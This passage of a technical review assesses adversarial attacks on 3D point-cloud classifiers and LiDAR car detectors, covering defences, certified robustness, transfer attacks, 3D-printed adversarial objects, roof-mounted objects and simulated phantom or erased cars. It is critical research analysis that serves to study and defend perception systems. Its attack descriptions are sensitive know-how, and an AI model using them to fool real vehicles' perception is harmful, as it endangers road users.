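The new training raised average accuracy over eight attacks on ModelNet40 from 37.9% to 53.1% for PointNet and from 45.6% to 65.7% for DGCNN. Adversarial training reached 44.2% and 66.0%. These averages include some mild attacks, such as deleting 100 important points, which left PointNet at 87.9% even without the new training. Under PGD, a repeated gradient attack, with an L-infinity bound, PointNet improved only from 11.4% to 32.8%. On real scans, its average rose only from 17.7% to 22.8%.

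FreqCert, the method in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, classifies a point cloud by majority vote. It finds the graph frequency at which each point has its largest response, then draws 32 overlapping samples of 128 points, each centred on a different frequency band. One classifier labels every sample, and an attack has to change many of these labels at once to change the result. Under PGD with an L2 norm of 1.25 for the whole cloud, PointNet's accuracy was 78.9% with FreqCert, 74.8% with DUP-Net and 74.1% with IF-Defense.

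### Are smoother attacks harder to remove?

Smooth deformations are harder to remove by deleting or filtering points. HiT-ADV bends the surface smoothly around a few centres, and PWAVEP recovered the least accuracy against it in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. PWAVEP's plain low-pass filter also did worst against HiT-ADV in seven of the eight. Such a filter keeps gradual variation across the shape, so it keeps most of a smooth bend.

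In Jung and colleagues' PointNet results, outlier removal has the same weakness, but surface restoration does not. The table again gives accuracy on attacked ModelNet40 clouds.

| Attack | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense | Adversarial training | APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 85.4 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 86.6 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 65.3 | 75.3 | 80.4 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| GeoA³ | 65.8 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
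| SI-Adv | 72.7 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 77.1 | 85.0 |
| HiT-ADV | 16.7 | 31.1 | 83.6 | 51.6 | 85.9 |

SOR reverses nearly all of the damage from Xiang and colleagues' attack, which relies on outliers, but almost none of the damage from HiT-ADV. IF-Defense works against both. It fits the points to a surface learned from whole objects, so it can detect a bent surface even when no point is isolated. APC's good result against HiT-ADV is less informative because its training data included that attack.

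An attack can also survive without keeping surfaces smooth. Tsai and colleagues' attack leaves rugged surfaces but keeps points close to their neighbours, which is what SOR checks. On DGCNN, SOR restored only 31.7% accuracy against it. Survival depends heavily on the exact settings too, so a rate from one paper is a poor guide to another set-up. HiT-ADV left PointNet at 16.7% under SOR in Jung and colleagues' test and at 59.6% in *PWAVEP*'s.

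### Did the attackers know about the defence?

*PWAVEP* gives its attackers full access to the classifier and the dataset, but reports no attack that takes the cleaning step into account. Jung and colleagues likewise report no attack that takes APC into account. The published results therefore show only how well the two defences work against attackers who do not anticipate them.

The figures for adversarial training in the last table probably have the same limitation. Xiang and colleagues' attack nearly always works when run directly on a network, yet the adversarially trained PointNet correctly classified 86.0% of the clouds from this attack. Jung and colleagues call their tests white-box, but they probably made these clouds for the original PointNet. Alonso and colleagues found that an adversarially trained PointNet kept only 21.6% accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity bound, compared with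 85.8% under PGD in Jung and colleagues' table. The attack budgets and training differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

Alonso and colleagues attacked their own retrained networks, which is a better test, but they don't say whether the attacks' gradients passed through the 17 added features. If the gradients stopped there, the attacks ignored part of the network's input and looked weaker than they were. Adding the features without the new penalty raised PointNet's average only from 37.9% to 39.1%, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation. But a network trained with both may rely more on the features, so the doubt remains. Similarly, the FreqCert paper gives the size of the PGD attacks but doesn't say whether they accounted for the sampling and voting.

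Attacks should also be checked against the undefended classifier, because a defence deserves little credit for stopping an attack that already fails without it. In Jung and colleagues' tests, PointNet++ without any defence still correctly classified 80.9% of the clouds from Xiang and colleagues' attack. That attack stops just past the decision boundary, and many versions of PointNet++ group points partly at random, so a second run on the same cloud may give the right label again.

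### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the label. Certified accuracy is the share of clouds that the system classifies correctly and for which the proof holds at that size. It should never exceed the accuracy under an attack of the same size.

Certificates for point clouds use different measures of perturbation size. According to the FreqCert paper, two earlier methods, PointGuard and PointCert, tolerate a limited number of corrupted points, and other work certifies robustness to rotations and similar changes of pose. A guarantee against five added points does not cover an attack that moves all 1,024 points slightly.

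FreqCert's certificate limits the L2 norm of the perturbation. One formula in the paper applies the limit to each point separately, but the theorems and experiments apply it to the whole cloud, which for 1,024 points is up to 32 times stricter. On ModelNet40, FreqCert certified at least some clouds up to a norm of 0.12. A perturbation of that size could move all 1,024 points by less than 0.004 each, or a single point by 0.12, which is about the usual spacing between points.

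A certificate stated in a global distance has the same blind spots as an attack penalised by one. On the flat grid used earlier, the harmless lift and the egg box both have a norm of 0.32, well outside the certified range. Most of the attacks in this literature also exceed 0.12. The L2-only attack in *Eidos* is an exception, averaging 0.071 on PointNet.

The certified radius is

$$R = \frac{\Delta\lambda \sqrt{K}}{8} \left(\sum_{i=1}^{p+1} g_{(i)}^2\right)^{1/2}$$

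K is the number of graph frequencies kept, 128 here, and Δλ is the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues at the cut-off. The values $g_{(i)}$ are the smallest margins in the cloud, where a point's margin measures how far its main frequency is from another band. p is the number of points that can change bands without overturning the vote. The method allows 15 of the 32 samples to change, and each point appears in four samples on average, so p can be at most 3.

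The formula doesn't account for the classifier. It limits how many samples receive different points, but the points that stay in a sample also move, and that alone can change a network's answer. The formula also ignores how close the vote was. Fifteen votes can change without risk to the result only if nearly all 32 samples agreed at the start. As printed, the radius seems to cover which points are grouped together rather than the final label, so a tester shouldn't rely on the 0.12 without a proof that addresses both problems.

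The comparison with randomised smoothing, an established method that classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input and takes a vote, is not very fair either. Smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02, but the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. In a cloud of radius 1, that moves a typical point by about 0.8 and leaves little of the object's shape.

### Why a perturbation fails on another network

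Attackers who can't inspect the target can build the perturbation on a network of their own, but it usually doesn't transfer. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that only 6.8% of the clouds that Xiang and colleagues' attack made for PointNet also fooled DGCNN. For GeoA³ the figure was 7.2%.

They attribute the poor transfer to attacks overfitting to the source network. Each network misclassifies its own region of point clouds, and a gradient search takes the shortest path into the source network's region. The regions of two networks only partly overlap, so the search often stops at a cloud that the second network still classifies correctly. PointNet and DGCNN also rely on different features, so moving one of PointNet's critical points may hardly affect DGCNN.

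Pang and colleagues marked the 200 most important points for each of several networks and found that they largely coincided, for instance on an airplane's nose, wings and tail. Their attack, CFG, is designed to damage the features computed from such parts. At a middle layer of the source network, it uses gradients to measure how much each feature supports the correct label, then adds a term that suppresses the most important ones. In DGCNN the second layer worked best. The first had not yet formed useful features, and later ones seemed too specific to that network.

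The feature term accounts for almost all of the gain. With PointNet as the source and an L-infinity bound of 0.18, the attack without this term fooled DGCNN 2.4% of the time and one version of PointNet++ 11.6% of the time. Adding the term raised these rates to 39.3% and 72.6%.

*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (January 2026) argues that features taken from one network are still too specific to it. Its attack, CoSA, uses an autoencoder to compress the cloud into 384 numbers, which the autoencoder can also turn back into a cloud. CoSA then describes the object as a mixture of five typical examples of its class and changes those examples along only three shared directions. With so few directions, the search can't overfit to small quirks of the source network and has to change the object as a whole.

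In the ablation, transfer from PointNet to DGCNN was 27.4% with neither restriction, 32.2% with only the limited directions, 52.3% with only the class examples and 55.1% with both. Most of the benefit therefore comes from rebuilding the object out of five examples. This may be because a rebuilt chair loses some of its own detail, so another network might misclassify it even without an attack. The ablation does not test this, as it has no control with unperturbed rebuilt clouds.

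### The price of transfer

The next table uses CoSA's published results to compare attacks generated on PointNet with a bound of 0.18. The L2 distances must be per-point averages, because whole-cloud norms that small would be incompatible with the Chamfer distances. The published Hausdorff distances are squared, so the table gives their square roots. PCT is a transformer, and PointMamba is a state-space model, a newer type of network. AdvPC and PF-Attack are earlier attacks designed to transfer between classifiers.

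| Attack | Average movement | Farthest point | Success on DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.003 | 0.08 | 1.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 0.014 | 0.15 | 6.0% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| AdvPC | 0.024 | 0.08 | 22.4% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| AOF | 0.042 | 0.11 | 29.4% | 25.7% | 36.5% |
| CoSA | 0.068 | 0.10 | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |
| PF-Attack | 0.070 | 0.14 | 24.8% | 23.4% | 38.2% |
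| CFG | 0.093 | 0.16 | 39.3% | 30.4% | 50.8% |

No attack with an average movement below 0.02 fooled another network more than 7% of the time. The two most transferable attacks moved points by 0.07 and 0.09, which people would probably notice because the points are usually 0.11 apart. But movement alone doesn't produce transfer, since CoSA fooled DGCNN twice as often as PF-Attack while moving points about as far. CoSA's lead over CFG is less certain because CFG's results may mix copied figures with new ones from other clouds. Several of its transfer rates match Pang and colleagues' to the decimal, but its rate on PointNet itself does not.

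The bound is too loose to be much of a guide to visibility. A point may move up to 0.18 under the stricter setting and up to 0.45, almost half the object's radius, under the looser one. Raising the bound to 0.45 increased CFG's success rate on DGCNN from 39.3% to 49.3% but left GeoA³'s at 7.2%, presumably because GeoA³'s own penalties kept its points well within both limits.

GeoA³'s results suggest that imperceptibility and transfer don't go together, contrary to what Liu and Hu had argued in their earlier paper on ITA, the attack along surface normals. They reasoned that networks generally learn the geometry of shapes, so a perturbation that preserves geometry should look equally harmless to all of them and keep working. But a perturbation that leaves intact everything networks have in common can succeed only through something peculiar to the source network. To transfer, it has to change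 features that many networks use, and those are mostly features of the visible shape. Besides preserving geometry, ITA trains a second model to distort the altered cloud as harmfully as possible, and searches for perturbations that survive.

The same reasoning explains an odd result with defences. SOR reduced CoSA's success on PointNet, its source network, from 97.7% to 42.3%. On DGCNN, the same clouds succeeded 55.1% of the time without SOR and 55.2% with it. SOR causes some errors itself, since it raised the success of Xiang and colleagues' attack on DGCNN from 1.4% to 11.5%. Even so, it removed little of what fooled DGCNN. Adversarial training did better, cutting the rate to 30.1%.

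### Label-only attacks and other networks

An attacker may also be able to query the target but see only the label it returns, with no gradient or score to follow. Label-only attacks typically start from a cloud that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original in small steps, checking after each step that the label is still wrong. 3DHacker (2023) uses graph frequencies to find such a starting point near the decision boundary. Pang and colleagues object that these attacks need very many queries, which an operator can notice. A label-only success rate therefore means little without both the number of queries and the distortion.

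Researchers have tested transfer well beyond PointNet and DGCNN. CFG's adversarial clouds, made on PointNet with a bound of 0.18, fooled Point Transformer 65.6% of the time, PointConv 68.1%, CurveNet 29.2% and PointCNN 32.7%. The fooling rates for the two transformers, Point Transformer and PCT, differ widely, so a network's general type doesn't predict how vulnerable it is.

The source network also matters. With perturbations built on PointMamba instead, CFG fooled DGCNN only 12.5% of the time on ModelNet40, compared with 40.7% for AOF, which changes low frequencies, and 45.5% for CoSA. This counts against the idea that a middle layer of any network reveals the features that all networks share. On ScanObjectNN, however, CFG transferred from PointMamba to DGCNN 61.7% of the time. Pang and colleagues attribute the generally higher rates on that dataset to target networks that handle real scans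 poorly.

None of these tests targets a large pretrained 3D model. CoSA uses a pretrained model, a modified Point-MAE, but only as the attacker's autoencoder. Large pretrained models learn from more varied shapes than ModelNet40 contains, which could make them harder to fool with a perturbation built on PointNet, but the current results are not enough to tell.

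## From edited files to real objects and sensors

Editing coordinates in a file can expose a classifier's weakness, but it doesn't fool a car or a robot, whose sensors measure an object's surface again with every scan. The beams land in new places each time, the distance readings contain noise, and the sensor records only the side facing it, minus any part that other objects block. A perturbation that depends on the exact positions of 1,024 points therefore disappears before the data reaches the classifier. A change in the object's shape can survive if it is large enough for the sensor to detect.

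### From a point cloud to a printed object

To turn an altered cloud into a physical object, an attacker has to join the points into a mesh and print it. Wen and colleagues tested the meshing step with the second version of GeoA³, which moves points only along the normals and keeps their spacing even. They sampled 10,000 points from each ModelNet40 object, about ten times the usual number, and attacked each cloud with a randomly chosen target class. They then rebuilt a surface from the altered cloud, sampled new points from it and classified those.

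The attack still reached its target on 19.65% of objects with PointNet, 11.20% with PointNet++ and 8.24% with DGCNN. The attack of Tsai and colleagues succeeded less often under the same treatment, at 14.78%, 6.24% and 4.17%. Ordinary GeoA³ had succeeded every time against PointNet on unprocessed clouds. Evidently, most of what fools the classifier is the placement of the points, or surface detail too fine to survive the reconstruction.

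Wen and colleagues then printed 15 objects and scanned the prints, and 11 of them (73%) still fooled PointNet. But they had picked all 15 from attacks that had survived digital resampling, so the 73% accounts only for losses from printing and scanning. For an object chosen at random, the success rate would be about 73% of 19.65%, or 14%. With so few prints, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% runs from 48% to 89%, which puts the overall rate between about 9% and 17%. This estimate assumes that the 15 objects were typical of the successes and that the attacks that failed digitally would also fail in print.

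### Changing the mesh itself

An attacker who has the object's original mesh can skip the reconstruction. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) move the mesh's vertices and sample a new cloud from the altered surface during the search. Their attack, ε-ISO, tries to preserve lengths measured along the surface. They call two surfaces ε-isometric if the map between them multiplies the length of any short curve by a factor between 1 − nε and 1 + nε, for some constant n.

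Lengths are hard to constrain directly, so ε-ISO penalises changes in Gaussian curvature, which it calculates at each corner v of the mesh:

$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i(v)}{A(v)}$$

The θ values are the angles at v of the triangles that meet there, and A is the area around v. On a flat surface the angles add up to 2π, so K is zero.

Miao and colleagues present a proof that similar Gaussian curvature makes two surfaces ε-isometric, but it assumes part of its conclusion by using the same distance coordinates on both surfaces. Stretching a flat sheet to twice its width is a counterexample, since it doubles some of the lengths but keeps the curvature at zero. The curvature penalty also does not prevent ridges. If alternate rows of the flat grid rise and fall by 0.01, like corrugated cardboard, the links between rows tilt by 27 degrees but the Gaussian curvature stays at zero. Two further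 penalties, on smoothness and edge length, probably prevent the worst of these distortions.

The attack works well all the same. The table shows the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded on newly sampled points.

| Attack | What it alters | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Points, then a rebuilt mesh | 14.78 | 6.24 | 4.17 |
| GeoA³, surface version | Points, then a rebuilt mesh | 19.65 | 11.20 | 8.24 |
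| Mesh Attack | Original mesh | 88.10 | 94.79 | 66.79 |
| ε-ISO | Original mesh | 98.45 | 99.58 | 84.16 |

The first two rows match Wen and colleagues' results exactly, so Miao and colleagues probably copied them. The largest jump is between the attacks on points and Mesh Attack, an older method that often distorts objects badly. Working on the mesh therefore seems to matter more for success than the curvature penalty. An attacker with only a scan of the object doesn't have this advantage. When Lou and colleagues ran ε-ISO on point clouds, it survived statistical outlier removal only 19.79% of the time against PointNet, compared with 85.42% in Miao and colleagues' test.

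A printed object can also face the scanner at any angle. Miao and colleagues therefore made a version of the attack that repeatedly searches for the rotations that hinder it most and optimises against them. It succeeded on 82.50% of objects with PointNet, compared with 76.20% for the standard method, which averages over random rotations. Both versions needed larger changes, with a Chamfer distance of 0.0074 instead of 0.0031.

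For the physical test, Miao and colleagues randomly selected 50 objects from each version, then printed and scanned all 100. They reported success rates on PointNet of 80.12% for the worst-case version and 72.36% for the averaging version, close to the digital rates. The random selection makes these results far more informative than a rate for hand-picked successes. But 50 objects can't produce a rate of 80.12%, since each object counts for 2 percentage points. They may have scanned each print several times, but they don't explain the figure. If 40 of 50 prints worked, the 95% confidence interval would be 67% to 89%, too wide to confirm that the worst-case version is better in print.

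### Larger deformations

HiT-ADV's smooth deformations should suit printing. Lou and colleagues point out that outliers distort the printed object, but discarding them weakens the attack. For the physical version of HiT-ADV, they resample the cloud before each step of the search and apply the rotation, scaling and shift that most hinder the attack. This forces the search to rely on deformation. They printed and rescanned some of the results and show successful examples in a figure, but they give no success rate or number of objects, so the paper doesn't show how often the method works in print.

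In their paper on shape perturbations, Liu and colleagues allow their attacks to change the object visibly. One alternates between moving the points and resampling part of the estimated surface. Another attaches thin sticks to the object, and a third uses "sinks" that pull the surrounding surface towards them. After outlier removal, these attacks still fooled PointNet on 82% to 87% of clouds, compared with 57% for a gradient attack with an L2 limit.

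These tests were all digital, and deleting points is a milder test than scanning because the surviving points keep their exact positions. Even the resampling attack redraws only the 500 least influential points and leaves the other 524 where the search put them. Liu and colleagues believe that effective but imperceptible physical attacks are very hard to make without large changes in a few places. Miao and colleagues' 3D-printed objects are the best evidence against this view, although the team used pictures and geometric scores to judge how natural the objects looked.

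### What a driving system receives

A car's software has to find objects before it can classify them, so it uses a detector, a network that takes in a whole scene and draws a box around each car or pedestrian. The scanner behind KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, has 64 beams about 0.4 degrees apart. The beams are 14 cm apart at 20 metres and 28 cm apart at 40 metres, where only about five cross a car 1.5 metres high. When a car 4.5 metres long is scaled to fit the unit ball, a shift of 0.01 corresponds to about 2.5 cm on the real car. An attacker can't predict where on the car each beam will land, so a pattern of such small shifts from point to point is unlikely to reach the detector intact.

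Converting a point cloud to another format can weaken a perturbation, even when no physical sensor is involved. Many driving systems convert the cloud into a range image, in which each pixel stores a distance. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, attacked a network that labels every point in a street scene. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.527 without an attack, 0.444 when they perturbed the 3D points before the conversion, and 0.365 when they perturbed the range image directly. The researchers attribute the difference between the two attacks to rounding and distortion in the conversion. The direct attack is stronger but even less realistic, since it requires access to data inside the car.

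Their countermeasure is a network that cleans the range image. It has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the network it protects. It raised the score from 0.365 to 0.460, recovering 59% of the drop, slightly less than the "over 60%" in the paper's text. The researchers also installed it on a demonstration vehicle.

### Objects on car roofs

An object on a car's roof can stop another vehicle's detector from recognising the car. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on five detectors in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. They started with a flattened sphere, with a scale of 0.7 metres horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically, and adjusted its shape to lower the detector's confidence, with a penalty for roughness. If those figures are radii, as the description suggests, the starting shape is as wide as many car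 roofs.

Their "attack success rate" is the percentage drop in the detector's average precision. On KITTI, for instance, an optimised object cut PointPillars' average precision from 77.6% to about 43.5%, a relative drop of 44%. This does not mean that the detector missed 44% of the cars. The table gives the drops for the other four detectors, on KITTI and in scenes from the driving simulator CARLA.

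| Detector | KITTI: plain sphere | KITTI: optimised shape | CARLA: plain sphere | CARLA: optimised shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3 | 35.2 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 38.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| SECOND | 9.6 | 17.5 | 47.0 | 46.1 |

On KITTI, where Cheng and colleagues had optimised the shapes, optimisation made a large difference. In the CARLA scenes, it clearly helped only against PointRCNN, and the plain sphere did slightly better than the optimised shapes against PV-RCNN and SECOND. Much of the effect there seems to come from having a large, unfamiliar object on the roof. Without a plain sphere for comparison, a study of roof objects would wrongly attribute the whole effect to the attack.

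Optimisation was more useful against PointPillars. In a simulated drive behind another car, with sensor noise added, PointPillars had a precision of 0.70 with nothing on the roof, 0.37 with the sphere and 0.20 with an optimised shape. Noise therefore doesn't necessarily protect a detector from a change this large.

In a single demonstration, Cheng and colleagues also printed one object, put it on a small car and misled a system that used a real LiDAR. They left physical tests out of their formal evaluation because of the cost and the lack of a standard set-up. They also set the strength of every laser return to zero there, so the effect of the object's material is unknown.

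### Phantom and missing cars

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor, so that it records objects that aren't there or misses ones that are. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of interference in 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested nine detectors. They placed phantom cars 15 to 20 metres ahead, using returns recorded from real cars. To hide a real car, they deleted most or all of the points in a sector around it.

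The next table shows five of the detectors. A phantom counts as detected if the detector draws a box that overlaps the intended one by at least 70%, and a real car counts as missed if no box overlaps its true box by that much. The phantoms here contained 500 to 1,000 points and stayed at a fixed place on the road.

| Detector | Input | Phantom detected | Real car missed, all points removed | Real car missed, 90% removed |
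|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One frame | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | One frame and camera images | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | Four frames | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | Eight frames | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 frames | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Adding a camera did not solve the problem. LoGoNet missed the real car every time the LiDAR points were gone, even though the car was still visible in the camera images it received. The model had presumably learned to rely mainly on the LiDAR.

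Using several frames helped against removal but made phantoms more convincing, most clearly in the comparison between the two versions of CenterPoint. The latest frame still dominates the result. In one removal test, the four-frame version missed about 47% of targets after one altered frame and about 90% after four. When a clean frame then arrived, the miss rate fell to about 15%, although the other three frames were still altered.

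Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors accept phantoms because of how they are trained. Developers often add training examples by copying cars from one recorded scene into another, sometimes in places where a real scanner couldn't have seen them. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from a memory module the researchers added to another detector, PHiM, to predict which parts of the scene should be occupied. The module reduced missed cars in all six removal settings, by at most 4.6 percentage points, but increased phantom detections in five of the six injection settings. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would be a more direct test.

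These results come from simulated interference, though Zhang and colleagues based the removal rates on published hardware tests. They also cite physical experiments that produced false detections at rates of 51% to 98% on PointPillars and SECOND, both older detectors. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found recent detectors as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as their predecessors. None of these figures measures how often a car would brake or crash, which also depends on how the software tracks objects and plans its route.

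### Does the change have to be invisible?

An attack on a car probably doesn't need to be imperceptible. Nobody in the car compares the incoming points with a clean original, and other drivers have no reason to inspect the surface of a roof load. An attacker would do better with a visible object that looks as if it belongs there. Cheng and colleagues found that an object's volume, smoothness and departure from the original sphere had no clear relation to its success against the detector it was made for. Objects with a larger area seen from above transferred better to other detectors, so keeping the object small could weaken the attack. The researchers didn't ask people whether the objects looked suspicious, which would be a more useful test here than whether anyone could spot a small dent.

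Attacks on cameras already use this kind of disguise. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that resemble a road surface and make camera-based detectors see objects that aren't there. It also notes that altering LiDAR data typically takes complex equipment, such as laser components or an industrial 3D printer. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a car's perception may therefore prefer to target its cameras.

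Geometric constraints still have a practical use when an object has to be printed and scanned. Miao and colleagues note that self-intersecting surfaces can prevent printing and that dense bumps can interfere with scanning. A smoothness penalty helps with both problems, whether or not anyone would notice the bumps.

Imperceptibility could matter more for robots that handle objects, since people in a warehouse or factory may inspect the same objects at close range. The evidence here is much thinner, because none of the physical experiments above used a robot arm. The printed ModelNet40 objects are the closest substitute. A depth camera at short range can pick up finer detail than a car's LiDAR at 20 metres, which would help a subtle attack, but it usually sees only one side of the object. A robot that mistakes a vase for a bottle may also still pick it up, so a wrong label doesn't always mean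 a failed grasp. A proper test would present a robot arm with altered and unaltered prints in random positions and count failed grasps as well as wrong labels.
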